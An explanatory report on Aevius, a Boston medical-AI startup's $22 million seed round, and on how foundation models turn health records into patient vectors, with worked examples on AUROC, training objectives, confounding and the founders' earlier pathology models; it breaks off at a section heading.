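# Aevius, its $22 million seed round and the evidence for its medical foundation models

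## The funding round and what Aevius says it is building

Aevius is a Boston company that develops artificial intelligence models for medical records. It came out of Mass General Brigham, the health system that runs Massachusetts General Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital. On 17 November 2026 it announced a $22 million seed round led by the software investor Insight Partners. Its models turn a hospital's data on a patient (diagnosis codes, test results, doctors' notes, scans, tissue slides) into one list of numbers, which the company says it updates as new information arrives. Hospitals, insurers and drug companies would build their own tools on that list, for example to estimate a patient's risk of a disease or to find people who qualify for a drug trial.

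### The money and the founders

Davis (2026), in *Aevius raises $22M for clinical intelligence platform*, reported for the trade newsletter Axios Pro that chief executive Rowland Pettit described the money as seed funding. A seed round is normally a young company's first sizeable sale of shares to professional investors. The company tends to have a team, a prototype and little or no revenue, so investors are mostly betting on the founders and the idea. This round is large for the United States, where seed rounds are more often a few million dollars. Its size is some evidence of investors' confidence in the founders and of the cost of training models, but very little evidence of whether the product works.

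According to Dina (2026), in *Our mission is to make medicine computable*, Aevius plans to spend the money on developing its models and product, commercial deployment, and hiring engineering, clinical and commercial staff. The company gave no valuation, so outsiders cannot work out how much of it the investors bought. If $22 million bought a fifth of the shares, the company was worth $110 million after the round, but if it bought a tenth, the company was worth $220 million. Aevius also named no customers. That is unremarkable for a company that dates only from 2026, according to Chaturvedi (2026) in *Aevius Raises $22 Million in Funding Led by Insight Partners*, but it means the announcement identifies no hospital or insurer that could describe using the product.

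Insight Partners already invests in related businesses, including Proscia, which makes digital pathology software, and TetraScience, which prepares laboratory data for AI (Insight Partners, *HealthTech Portfolio Overview*). Other investors are backing similar ideas. One day before the Aevius announcement, *Knit Health raises $35m for Med-BEAM, a world model for healthcare* (Dina, 2026) reported a larger round for Knit Health, a rival.

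Aevius has four founders. Pettit, a physician-scientist, runs the company, and Ming Yang (Max) Lu is chief technology officer. *Mass General Brigham Spinout Aevius Raises $22M to Make Medicine Computable* (Pennic, 2026) lists the other two, Faisal Mahmood and Long Phi Le, as founders without an executive title. All four were on the founding team of Modella AI, a cancer-focused company that AstraZeneca bought in January 2026. They also co-wrote *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 research paper on a patient-record model named Apollo.

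Eric Topol, a cardiologist and well-known researcher in digital medicine, chairs Aevius's scientific advisory board. Such boards advise companies but don't manage them, so his role is better read as a sign of his confidence in the company than as control over its product. In the company's press release, Topol said the value of medical AI will depend on how well it promotes accuracy, which is a fair standard for judging Aevius.

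A "spinout" is a company that people from an institution start around work they did there. Mass General Brigham used the word in this sense when it announced AIwithCare, which researchers from the health system founded around a tool for screening patients for clinical trials. Readers cannot tell from the word whether the new company may use the institution's patient data, or on what terms.

### The vocabulary of the product

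Aevius describes its product in terms that come from research on medical records. Most of them can be explained with one invented patient, a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes.

Her electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that her health provider keeps on her. It holds a diagnosis code for diabetes, a blood test from March showing high average blood sugar, a prescription for metformin, a nurse's note that her feet have been numb since spring and that she often skips the evening dose, and a link to a photograph of her retina. Each dated entry is called an event. Someone with a long illness can accumulate thousands of them.

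The diagnosis code, the blood test value and the prescription are structured data because, unlike the nurse's note and the photograph, they sit in fixed fields that a computer can sort and count. A lot of older work relies on structured data because they are easy to process, but they are less factual than they look. Diagnosis codes often reflect a clinic's billing needs more than the patient's true condition, according to MedCity News' *Mass General Brigham Spins Out Generative AI Startup*, which makes it hard to establish who meets the criteria for a trial. For example, a clinic might have entered a diabetes code because it had to justify a test.

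A modality is one kind of data, such as laboratory tests, clinical notes or retinal photographs. Each can contain facts that the others lack. In this woman's file, the numb feet and missed doses appear only in the note, and only the photograph could show early damage to the eye. A model restricted to codes and blood tests would miss all of this. A multimodal model takes in several modalities together, and Pennic mentions pathology, imaging and genomics as the specialised ones that Aevius has in mind.

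Developers train a foundation model once on a large body of data and then adapt it to many tasks. Suppose a hospital wants to predict kidney failure, emergency readmission and a rare nerve disease. The older approach is to build a separate model for each, using patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. For the rare disease, there might be only 300 such patients, too few to train a large model from scratch. With a foundation model, most of the training happens beforehand on all patients' records, and the hospital adds a prediction head for each question. A prediction head is a simple model that turns the foundation model's output into one answer, such as a three-year risk. Three hundred patients may be enough to train one.

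A prediction head works on the patient representation, also called an embedding, which is the list of numbers (a vector) into which the model compresses a patient's history. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three. Say the model turns our patient's history into (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), a second patient's into (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and a third's into (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). No single number stands for something like blood pressure or age. The information is in where the vectors lie relative to one another. The straight-line distance between the first two is about 0.17, and between the first and the third about 1.15, so the model represents the first two patients as similar and the third as different.

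Now the woman has a kidney biopsy with a bad result. The model processes her history again with the new event in it, and her vector moves to (0.3, 0.8, 0.3). She is now about 0.81 from the second patient and about 0.24 from the third, so the third is now her nearest neighbour. This change is good only if the model learned to put patients close together for medically sensible reasons, and the arithmetic cannot show whether it did.

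### What Aevius proposes to sell

Aevius calls its product a "refreshable multimodal patient representation". This is a vector built from several modalities, and the system recalculates it when something new happens to the patient. Pettit's slogan for the larger aim is to "make medicine computable".

A system with "refreshable" vectors might recalculate a patient's vector within seconds of a new blood test, or only once a night. The difference would matter a lot on a hospital ward but hardly at all to a drug company planning a trial. Refreshing a vector is also different from retraining the model that produces it. If Aevius retrains the model, all the vectors can shift, and a prediction head that a customer fitted to the old ones may stop working until someone refits it. This is a common engineering problem with known remedies, but a customer who has built twenty tools on one representation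 would want to know how Aevius handles it.

Aevius's commercial idea is to use one patient representation for many purposes. Pennic names hospital networks, health plans and drug companies as the intended users and lists five uses. The company gives these uses as headings, so the explanation after each one here describes how it is usually done with a patient representation. Aevius may do it differently.

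- Forecasting outcomes. A prediction head takes the vector and returns a risk, such as the chance of kidney failure within three years. This is the use that outsiders could most easily check, since the outcome either happens or does not.
- Finding similar patients. The system looks for the vectors closest to a given one, as in the example above. A doctor with a puzzling case could see how comparable patients fared. There is no single correct answer to "who is similar?", so this is harder to grade. Two patients can have near-identical kidneys and completely different hearts.
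- Tracking disease over time. Each refresh leaves a new position, and the series of positions forms a path. The path has no clinical units, so somebody still has to connect a movement of 0.3 with anything a doctor would recognise as getting worse.
- Finding candidate biomarkers. A biomarker is a measurable sign that goes along with a disease or with a response to treatment, such as a protein in the blood. Researchers might group patients by their vectors and then ask which measurements separate the group that responded to a drug from the group that did not. "Candidate" is an important word here, because laboratory and clinical work has to follow.
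- Selecting patients for trials. A company running a trial wants a list of people who probably qualify. A vector can narrow the field, but trial criteria tend to be exact ("no stroke in the past six months"), and compression can blur exactly that sort of fact. A final check against the EHR itself would still be necessary.

Chaturvedi adds a sixth, assessing health risks across a population, which would mean running the forecasts for all of an insurer's members and adding them up.

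The company contrasts this plan with giving the record to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to Pennic's account of the argument, text-only language models reconstruct a patient's context for each question. A model would go through the notes once to answer a question about the risk of kidney failure, then again to answer one about readmission. Aevius would process the history once and reuse the result.

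There are two complaints here, about repeated work and about text. The first is valid but limited. A hospital with 100,000 patients and 20 questions about each would need two million readings of a record if it asked one question at a time. With a reusable representation, it would need 100,000 passes through the large model and two million runs of prediction heads, which take very little compute. But a hospital can also put all 20 questions to a language model in one reading, or have the model write a summary once and keep it. The reusable representation therefore saves work mostly on questions that nobody thought of at the start, and those do not have a prediction head yet. Someone has to collect patients with known outcomes and use their data to fit one. A language model can attempt a new question immediately, in words, and can point to the note it relied on.

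The second complaint is that a tissue slide or a genome does not fit into text. But a pathologist's written report on the slide does, and it may hold most of what matters for many questions. The leading general-purpose models also now accept images, so a text-only model is a weaker comparison. Experiments would need to show that Aevius's representation gives more accurate answers than a current language model with access to the same record.

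The same health system has already produced a working example of the other approach for trial selection, one of the five uses. AIwithCare's screening tool uses generative AI to judge whether patients are eligible for trials, and Mass General Brigham reports that it significantly outperformed manual screening. The comparison didn't include a patient representation, but it does suggest that Aevius faces a working alternative in trial selection.

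The two approaches may also be used together. Pennic includes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and usually run on language models, among the things that would be built on top of the representation. An agent could read the notes to find what someone wrote down and call a prediction head to get a number. On that reading, the company objects only to using language models alone.

### How researchers score a forecast

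Most published evidence on models of this type consists of AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose researchers follow five patients for three years, and two develop kidney failure. The model had given those two risks of 0.80 and 0.40, and the other three risks of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Pairing each patient who develops kidney failure with each who does not gives six pairs.

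| | No kidney failure, risk 0.60 | No kidney failure, risk 0.30 | No kidney failure, risk 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure, risk 0.80 | right order | right order | right order |
| Kidney failure, risk 0.40 | wrong order | right order | right order |

The model put five of the six pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If the model had halved every risk, to 0.40 and 0.20 for the two who fell ill and 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the others, the AUROC would still be 0.83, although a patient who heard "40 percent" would now hear "20 percent". Calibration is how closely the stated risks match the real frequencies, and a doctor deciding on treatment needs a model that is well calibrated as well as one that ranks patients correctly.

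The second limit is that when an outcome is rare, a model can have a high AUROC even though most of its alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients will develop a disease, and a model raises an alarm for 80 of them and for 990 of the 9,900 who will stay well. Under standard assumptions about how the scores spread, its AUROC is about 0.93, which looks excellent, but only 80 of its 1,070 alarms are right, or roughly one in 13. That could be acceptable if an alarm leads to a cheap blood test, but probably not if it leads to a biopsy.

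### What is not public

According to Dina, the company did not disclose its valuation or customers. The lack of technical detail is a larger gap for anyone trying to judge the technology. The launch coverage appears not to describe any specific Aevius model, including its name, its size or the patients whose records were used to train it. It also appears to contain no test results, such as an AUROC for any outcome, a comparison with a baseline (the simpler method that a new model ought to beat) or external validation, which is a test on patients from an institution or country that supplied no training data. These omissions are not unusual in a seed-stage launch announcement, and the company may well have results that it has not released.

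The launch reports also do not give the terms between Aevius and Mass General Brigham. When researchers start a company based on work done at a hospital, the hospital normally owns the inventions and licenses them, often for some mix of fees, royalties and shares. Access to patient records requires separate permissions. Aevius might have a licence to a model already trained on the health system's records, continuing access to the records themselves, or rights to the method only. In the last case, it would have to train on data from its customers or from elsewhere.

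How far the founders' research counts as evidence for the product depends on which of these is true. Zhang and colleagues trained and evaluated Apollo on more than three decades of records from a major US hospital system. Apollo closely resembles what Aevius describes, since both combine many modalities and a long history into one representation per patient. If Aevius has rights to Apollo or to the same records, Apollo's results are a reasonable first guess at what its product can do. If it has neither, the results show that the founders know how to build such a model when they have that much data, and a customer would have to ask where Aevius will get its data.

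## How medical records become one representation of a patient

Aevius has not disclosed the architecture of its models, but several research groups have published models that turn medical records into patient vectors. Most of these models put the patient's events in date order, turn each event into a vector, combine the vectors, and compress the result into one vector for the whole patient. Aevius's models may differ at any of these steps.

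### Turning events into vectors

Consider an invented man whose record holds five events.

| Event | Date | Age | Modality | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 March 2021 | 54 | diagnosis code | type 2 diabetes |
| 2 | 19 March 2021 | 54 | blood test | HbA1c 8.4% |
| 3 | 26 March 2021 | 54 | prescription | metformin |
| 4 | 3 June 2025 | 58 | image | kidney biopsy slide |
| 5 | 17 June 2025 | 58 | clinical note | swollen ankles; takes ibuprofen daily for back pain |

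HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diabetes.

These entries will go into a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which needs every input to be a vector of the same length. So each modality has an encoder, a function that turns an entry into numbers. For a diagnosis code, this can be a lookup table with one vector per code, which training gradually adjusts. For a note it is usually a small language model, and for a slide an image model. Their outputs differ in length (perhaps 768 numbers for the note and 1,024 for the slide), so the model multiplies each output by a matrix of learned weights, the projection, to bring them all to one length. Then it adds a vector for the patient's age or the time of the event:

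$$e_i = P_m(\mathrm{enc}_m(x_i)) + a(t_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the event, $m$ is its modality, $\mathrm{enc}_m$ and $P_m$ are the encoder and projection for that modality, and $a(t_i)$ is the vector for time. In a toy model with three-number vectors, the encoder and projection might turn the HbA1c result into (0.5, 0.2, −0.1). If the vector for age 54 is (0.1, 0.0, 0.2), adding it gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.1) for the event. The same result at age 58 would give a slightly different vector.

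Because all the projections map into one space, training can place a slide of a scarred kidney near the diagnosis code for chronic kidney disease. Zhang and colleagues report that the shared space in Apollo, the founders' research model, covers more than 100,000 kinds of medical event as well as images and text.

Models can encode numbers such as the 8.4% in different ways. *Multimodal BEHRT* (Mbaye, Danziger and colleagues, 2025), a model for breast cancer records, reduces each blood measurement to normal or abnormal and adds a rounded change since the previous visit, so an HbA1c of 8.4% and one of 12% would both count as abnormal. In *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) keep the exact value. Their vector for an event is the sum of a vector for the code and vectors computed from the value (if there is one) and the patient's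 age, which is very close to the formula above.

A common compromise is to sort the values of each test into ten ranges with equal numbers of results. The model can then treat "HbA1c, ninth range" as one token, the unit that a transformer processes, or as two, "HbA1c" and "ninth range". In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 74 prediction tasks, using models trained on records from a children's hospital in Toronto. Single tokens did better on 73 of the tasks, though by a small average of 0.008 AUROC, and needed 39.5% less computation in training. The researchers' explanation is that a shared "ninth range" token means high blood sugar after one code and failing kidneys after another, and the model has to learn each meaning from limited data. The advantage disappeared when they removed the values and left only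 the codes, which supports this explanation.

Encoders for images and text can be trained together with the rest of the model, as in *LongMoE* (2026), a model for patients with repeated visits. In *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs*, Liu, Placidi and colleagues (2026) instead used existing encoders for heart traces, chest X-rays and notes, and left them unchanged. This takes less computation, but the model then depends on the quality of those encoders. When they replaced a general-purpose language encoder with one trained on biomedical abstracts, the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care rose from 0.858 to 0.875, though they could not repeat all their runs, so some of that difference may be chance. Their encoders also produce many vectors for each note or image, which the model condenses to eight, so the formula's single vector per event is a simplification.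 In these experiments, adding the extra modalities mostly did not improve predictions.

### Combining the events

So far, each of the five vectors describes a separate event. Apart from the term for time, the biopsy slide's vector is the same whether or not the patient has diabetes. A transformer changes this with a calculation called attention.

The model computes three more vectors from each event's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update the slide's vector, it scores every event by taking the dot product of the slide's query and that event's key, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, uses them to average the events' values, and adds that average to the slide's old vector.

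Suppose the scores are 2 for the diabetes code, 1 for the HbA1c result and 0 for the prescription, ignoring the other events. The standard conversion raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The slide's new vector contains a good deal of information from the diabetes code, so the same slide in a patient without diabetes would have a different vector. Real models do this with several sets of queries, keys and values in parallel, and repeat it in each layer. Gupta and colleagues used six layers and Guo and colleagues used 28.

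What remains is to compress the updated events into one patient vector:

$$z = f(e_1, \ldots, e_n)$$

The function $f$ stands for the whole transformer and the compression at its end. Gupta and colleagues average the vectors of all the events, while Guo and colleagues take the vector of the last event, which can contain information from all the earlier ones. Their vector has 768 numbers, so for a patient with 1,000 events the compression keeps one number in a thousand. This loses some facts, and which ones it loses depends on how the developers trained the model.

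### Two ways to train

A new model's lookup tables, projections and attention layers start with random numbers. To train the model, developers hide part of a real record, have the model assign a probability to every event that could have been there, and adjust the numbers so that the true event gets a higher probability. This doesn't require labels from doctors, so the model can learn from every patient in the database.

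In masked training, the hidden events come from anywhere in the history, and the model can use what came before and after them. If $M$ is the set of hidden events, training minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \text{all events outside } M)$$

If the developers hide the HbA1c result, the model still has the diabetes code from a week earlier and the metformin prescription from a week later, both of which suggest high blood sugar. If the model assigns the true range a probability of 0.40, the loss for that event is −log 0.40, or 0.92, compared with 3.00 for a probability of 0.05.

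Next-event training has the model predict each event from earlier ones only:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{i=2}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Now the model has to predict the HbA1c result from the diabetes code alone. It might give the true result a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. It then predicts the prescription from the code and the result. The loss on the blood test is higher than before because the task is harder, so we can't tell from the two losses which model is better. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the model can use slides and notes to predict structured events, but it never has to produce a slide or note itself.

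Masked training suits a summary vector because every event's vector can draw on the whole record. Its main drawback is that the model learns only from predicting the hidden events in each pass. With 15% of events hidden, a history of 1,000 events gives 150 predictions to learn from, compared with 999 in next-event training. The 15% figure is a convention, and the loss can vary too. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) hides 15% of a patient's time steps and minimises the squared distance between the true and reconstructed event vectors. Developers can also combine objectives, as this paper does by adding next-word training on summaries of hospital stays.

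A model trained to predict the next event also produces a usable summary, but its distinctive ability is to simulate a patient's future. It predicts an event, adds it to the history, and repeats until, for example, discharge or death. To estimate a risk, researchers run many simulations for the same patient and count how often the outcome occurs. This method needs no prediction head or set of patients with known outcomes, but the outcome must be an event in the model's vocabulary, and the simulations require a lot of computation.

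Liu and colleagues used 20 simulations per patient, as did Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026). Twenty is enough to compare methods across thousands of patients, but the estimate for any one patient is coarse because it can only move in steps of 5 percentage points. If the model's underlying risk for a patient is 10%, the standard error is almost 7 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 900 simulations. If the underlying risk is 1%, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 simulations contains the outcome. By contrast, a prediction head returns a risk after the model processes the record once, using a few hundred more multiplications.

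The most direct comparison of the two objectives' accuracy comes from sleep recordings rather than health records. *Hypnos* (2026), a paper on a model of sleep physiology, reports very similar accuracy for both when the rest of the setup stays nearly the same. The practical advantage of predicting the next step was that one model could summarise, simulate and update itself as new data arrived. I expect health records to be messier than sleep signals, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

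Much of a medical record is routine, which weakens both objectives. A model can score well by predicting that a patient with a diabetes code will receive another at the next visit. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* warns that such repeats can inflate these models' measured performance unless researchers score new conditions separately.

One proposed remedy is to have the model predict the vector of a hidden part of the record instead of the exact events, in the hope that it will ignore unpredictable detail. Gupta and colleagues tried three versions of this on MIMIC-IV, a widely used research database of records from a Boston hospital. Plain masked training beat all three on all four outcomes. For death in intensive care, it had an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.757 for the best alternative. *Learning Patient Representations from Partial Observations through Reconstruction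 and Latent Prediction* (2026) found that the two approaches performed similarly and that combining them worked better than either alone. With a simple prediction head, the combination's AUROC across eight tasks was on average 0.017 higher than that of masked reconstruction alone. Predicting vectors looks more promising as an addition to masked training than as a replacement.

### From BEHRT to ETHOS

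Both objectives came from language models. Health researchers borrowed them by treating a record as a document, with visits as sentences and events as words.

Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *BEHRT*, applied masked training to the records of nearly 1.6 million people and then predicted the onset of 301 conditions. They reported average precision 8.0 to 10.8 percentage points higher than that of earlier deep-learning models. Average precision is higher when a model ranks true cases near the top of its list. BEHRT already added vectors together: *Deep Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty Estimation in Electronic Health Records* (2020) describes it as representing each entry as the sum of four vectors, for the medical code, the patient's age, the entry's position and the visit segment. *CORE-BEHRT* (2024) calls BEHRT a proof of concept and lists its successors, including one that restructures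 attention for patients with very long histories. A later related model, Multimodal BEHRT, joins one transformer for tables to another for doctors' reports.

CLMBR, a Stanford model, was trained to predict the next event in a patient's record. According to Placidi and colleagues, it showed that this training produces patient representations that transfer to new tasks, particularly when few patients have known outcomes. The hospital with 300 cases of a rare disease is in this situation. A later version, CLMBR-T-base, has 141 million adjustable numbers and was trained on data from 2.57 million patients, according to *Clin-JEPA* (2026).

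CLMBR still needed a prediction head for each question. In 2024, ETHOS converted MIMIC-IV records into tokens and used simulated futures to estimate risks without further training. Placidi and colleagues describe its results as competitive with models trained for the specific task. Aevius publicly describes a reusable representation, which sounds closer to BEHRT and CLMBR than to ETHOS, but the company could be using either objective or both.

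### The patient before and after a sixth event

Suppose a trained model compresses the man's five events into z = (0.6, 0.5, 0.2). A hospital wants his risk of kidney failure within three years. It has fitted a prediction head by logistic regression, as Guo and colleagues did for their tasks:

$$\text{risk} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let the fitted weights be w = (−1, 3, 1) and the constant b = −2.5. Then w·z = −0.6 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.1, and adding b gives −1.4. The sigmoid of −1.4 is 0.20, so his predicted risk is 20%.

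Similarity search uses the same vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle. Another patient, a woman with advanced kidney disease, has the vector (0.3, 0.9, 0.4). The dot product of the two patients' vectors is 0.18 + 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.71, the lengths are 0.81 and 1.03, and the similarity is 0.86.

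On 8 July 2025, a blood test adds a sixth event to his record. The test puts his estimated filtration rate, a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood, at 28, compared with 90 or more in healthy young adults. With this event included, the model returns z = (0.4, 0.9, 0.3).

| | After five events | After six events |
|---|---|---|
| Patient vector | (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.9, 0.3) |
| w·z + b | −1.4 | 0.1 |
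| Predicted risk of kidney failure | 20% | 52% |
| Cosine similarity with the woman | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Aevius probably uses "refreshable" to mean that a patient's vector can change while the model and the prediction head stay the same.

How much work a refresh takes depends on the training objective. In a next-event model, an old event's vector draws only on earlier events, so the vectors for the 2021 entries don't change. The software can store its intermediate results and process only the new test. In a masked model, each event's vector can draw on every other event, so the new test changes all the vectors and the software has to process the whole record again. Even a next-event model has to redo some work when an entry arrives late, such as a May note filed in July.

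The example also shows that similar patients can have different risks, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. A third patient at (0.3, 0.25, 0.1) has a vector in the same direction as the man's after five events, so their similarity is 1. But the prediction head gives this patient a risk of 12%, compared with 20% for the man. A customer who uses one representation both to find similar patients and to predict risk would have to check each use separately.

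### Why medical records are harder than text

Medical events, unlike the words in a sentence, can be separated by long gaps. Our patient has three events in two weeks and then none for more than four years. Gupta and colleagues point out that a fixed number of events can span very different lengths of time, and that a fixed period can contain very different amounts of information. Developers have tried several ways to include the time between events. Mbaye and colleagues add the time between visits, rounded to weeks or months. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026), which used Austrian hospital claims, pairs each admission with the time since the previous one.

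Encoding the time between events seems to improve predictions only slightly. Guo and colleagues found that, compared with models that had only the order of events, models that also had the patient's age in days scored 0.003 AUROC higher, while models with separate tokens for the intervals scored 0.003 lower. However, most of their tasks concerned what would happen during the current hospital stay. Spacing could matter more for a five-year forecast, where a kidney that failed over six months is very different from one that declined over ten years.

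#### Missing data and tests that nobody ordered

Most patients have never had a kidney biopsy, and many have no scans or genetic data either. A model built on a sequence of events can handle this fairly easily, since a patient without a biopsy just has a shorter sequence. Models that expect every modality at every visit need another solution. *LongMoE* fills the gaps with zeros, then estimates the missing vectors. Liu and colleagues mark missing modalities as missing instead of filling them in. They also prevent the model from using any scan or note dated at or after the event it is predicting, so that it cannot, for example, predict a heart attack from an X-ray that doctors took because of it.

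Filling in missing test results is risky because their absence can be informative. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect heart damage. If an emergency department patient has no troponin result, the doctor probably did not suspect damage, so the patient is probably at lower risk than one with a normal result. A model that replaces the missing result with an average value loses this information. Ordering a test also seems to carry information. When Guo and colleagues added separate events for the ordering and collection of a test, the average AUROC rose by 0.007, although training took about a third more computation.

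That clue reflects the doctor's decision to test as much as the patient's condition. If the emergency department starts giving everyone a troponin test, having had one will no longer indicate much about a patient's condition, and a model that learned the old pattern will misjudge patients until someone retrains it.

#### Long histories

Standard attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the computation grows with the square of the history's length. A history of 2,048 tokens takes 16 times as much computation as one of 512, the usual limit for models in the BEHRT family. In MIMIC-IV, the median history is 338 tokens under the ETHOS scheme, but 14.2% of patients have more than 2,048, according to Placidi and colleagues. With a different scheme for the same data, the figure was 22.2%, and in a database from American intensive care units it was 43.1%. A model with a limit of 2,048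 tokens has to drop part of these patients' histories, normally the oldest part, and these patients tend to be the sickest.

Guo and colleagues work around the limit by having most layers compare each token only with its neighbours, which allows 32,768 tokens. Mbaye and colleagues instead skip missing values and blood results that have not changed.

Long histories also distort training. A common shortcut joins all patients' histories into one long stream and cuts training examples from it. A patient with 10,000 tokens then supplies about 30 times as many predictions as the median patient, and one example can run from the end of one person's record into the start of another's. Without changing the model or the data, Placidi and colleagues gave patients more equal weight and stopped one person's events from influencing the vectors of another's. On four prediction tasks, this raised the area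 under the precision-recall curve, a score that drops when many alarms are false, by 2.7% relative to the shortcut.

#### Local habits

Two hospitals may record the same blood test under different codes or in different units, or order it at different rates. A model with a fixed vocabulary cannot represent a code that was not in its training data, and *Clin-JEPA* notes that adding one requires changing the vocabulary and retraining. When Guo and colleagues applied the Toronto vocabulary to the Boston data, 69.8% of events had no matching token.

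### Why a predicted risk is not the effect of a treatment

The prediction head estimates the man's risk of kidney failure at 52%. Adding a new prescription to his record and running the model again would not reliably show the drug's benefit, and reading the change in risk that way can be dangerous.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with kidney disease, a drug would lower each patient's risk of kidney failure by a fifth. Doctors give it mainly to patients who look severely ill.

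| | With the drug | Kidney failure | Without the drug | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 300 patients | 120 (40%) | 100 patients | 50 (50%) |
| Mild disease | 100 patients | 8 (8%) | 500 patients | 50 (10%) |
| All | 400 patients | 128 (32%) | 600 patients | 100 (17%) |

Patients do better on the drug among both severe and mild cases, but in the group as a whole, patients on the drug have almost twice the rate of kidney failure. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the drug and who develops kidney failure.

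Now suppose the record doesn't show severity. A model trained on these patients should predict a 32% risk for someone with the prescription and 17% for someone without. The model would have perfect calibration and a decent AUROC. But if a doctor deleted the prescription from a record, the predicted risk would fall by almost half. The doctor would probably conclude that the patient should stop the drug, and stopping it would make the patient worse.

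Richer data can help with this. If a biopsy slide shows how severe the disease is, a multimodal model can tell the two groups apart where a model of diagnosis codes could not. This is a reason to add modalities, but the benefit is limited because doctors also act on things that nobody writes down, such as how frail a patient looks. Simulated futures have the same problem. As Gupta and colleagues note, later entries in a record depend on clinical decisions as well as on the patient's condition, so a simulation imitates how doctors have treated such patients in the past.

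*Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that simulate patients over time, treats forecasting, simulating a treatment and comparing treatments as different capabilities that need different evidence. Claims about treatments require assumptions about cause and effect that a good forecast does not test. Ordinary BEHRT training does not answer causal questions. *CORE-BEHRT* cites a separate model for them, Targeted-BEHRT, which reproduced associations found in randomised trials.

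None of the uses that Aevius lists is estimating what a treatment would do for a patient, but two of them could be mistaken for it. A search for biomarkers can pick up a sign of how doctors treat a disease instead of a sign of the disease itself. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* (2026), in a commentary on Apollo, warns that pathology models have relied on confounded correlations of this general kind. Similarity search is probably the greater risk in daily practice. A doctor who retrieves the 50 patients most like a given patient may find that those who took a certain drug did worse. The doctor could easily conclude that the drug harmed them, when it may have been prescribed because they were already sicker.

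## The founders' earlier models and the sale of Modella AI

Three of Aevius's four founders worked for years on a single modality, the microscope slide, before they turned to whole medical records. The five pathology models described below came out of Mahmood's research group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School. Lu and Mahmood co-wrote the papers on all five, and Le co-wrote four. Pettit, the chief executive, wrote none of these papers but did co-write the later one on Apollo.

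### CLAM and the problem of the oversized slide

Pathologists diagnose disease by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue. A scanner can turn one slice into an image of a billion pixels or more, far too large for a neural network to process in one pass. A hospital archive may also record that a slide shows lung cancer but not which of its thousands of regions contain the tumour, and paying pathologists to outline the tumour on every slide is too expensive.

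In *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020) dealt with both problems using a four-step method called CLAM.

1. Software finds the tissue, ignores the empty glass and cuts the tissue into patches of 256 × 256 pixels.
2. An existing image network turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A colour patch holds 196,608 values, so this shrinks the data almost 200-fold.
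3. A small attention network gives each patch a score for its relevance to the diagnosis.
4. The model averages the patch vectors, weighted by those scores, and a classifier turns the resulting slide vector into a diagnosis.

The last two steps are called attention pooling:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k$$

Here $s$ is the slide vector, $h_k$ is the vector of patch $k$, and $a_k$ is that patch's weight, calculated from its score with the same conversion that transformers use. Suppose a slide has 10,000 patches and only 20 contain tumour. In a plain average, those 20 patches get 0.2% of the weight. If the attention network has learned to give tumour patches a score of 6 and all others 0, they get about 45%.

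The common alternative at the time was to judge a slide by its single most suspicious patch. This also finds small tumours, but the model learns from only one patch per slide, so it needs thousands of labelled slides. CLAM learns from every patch, and it uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as extra training examples, provisionally labelled as evidence for and against the diagnosis.

CLAM is now outdated as a technique, but it was well tested. The researchers trained it on public collections of 884 kidney, 1,967 lung and 899 lymph-node slides, then tested it on 399 slides from Brigham and Women's Hospital, which had supplied no training data. The AUROC was 0.973 for telling three kidney cancers apart, 0.975 for two lung cancers and 0.934 for finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The scores on held-out public slides had been 0.991, 0.956 and 0.953, so performance changed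 little at the new hospital. Training on about 170 kidney slides was enough for an AUROC above 0.94 on the public data. But when a pathologist photographed the Brigham lung slides through a microscope with a phone, the AUROC fell by 0.10.

### UNI and CONCH: better vectors for each patch

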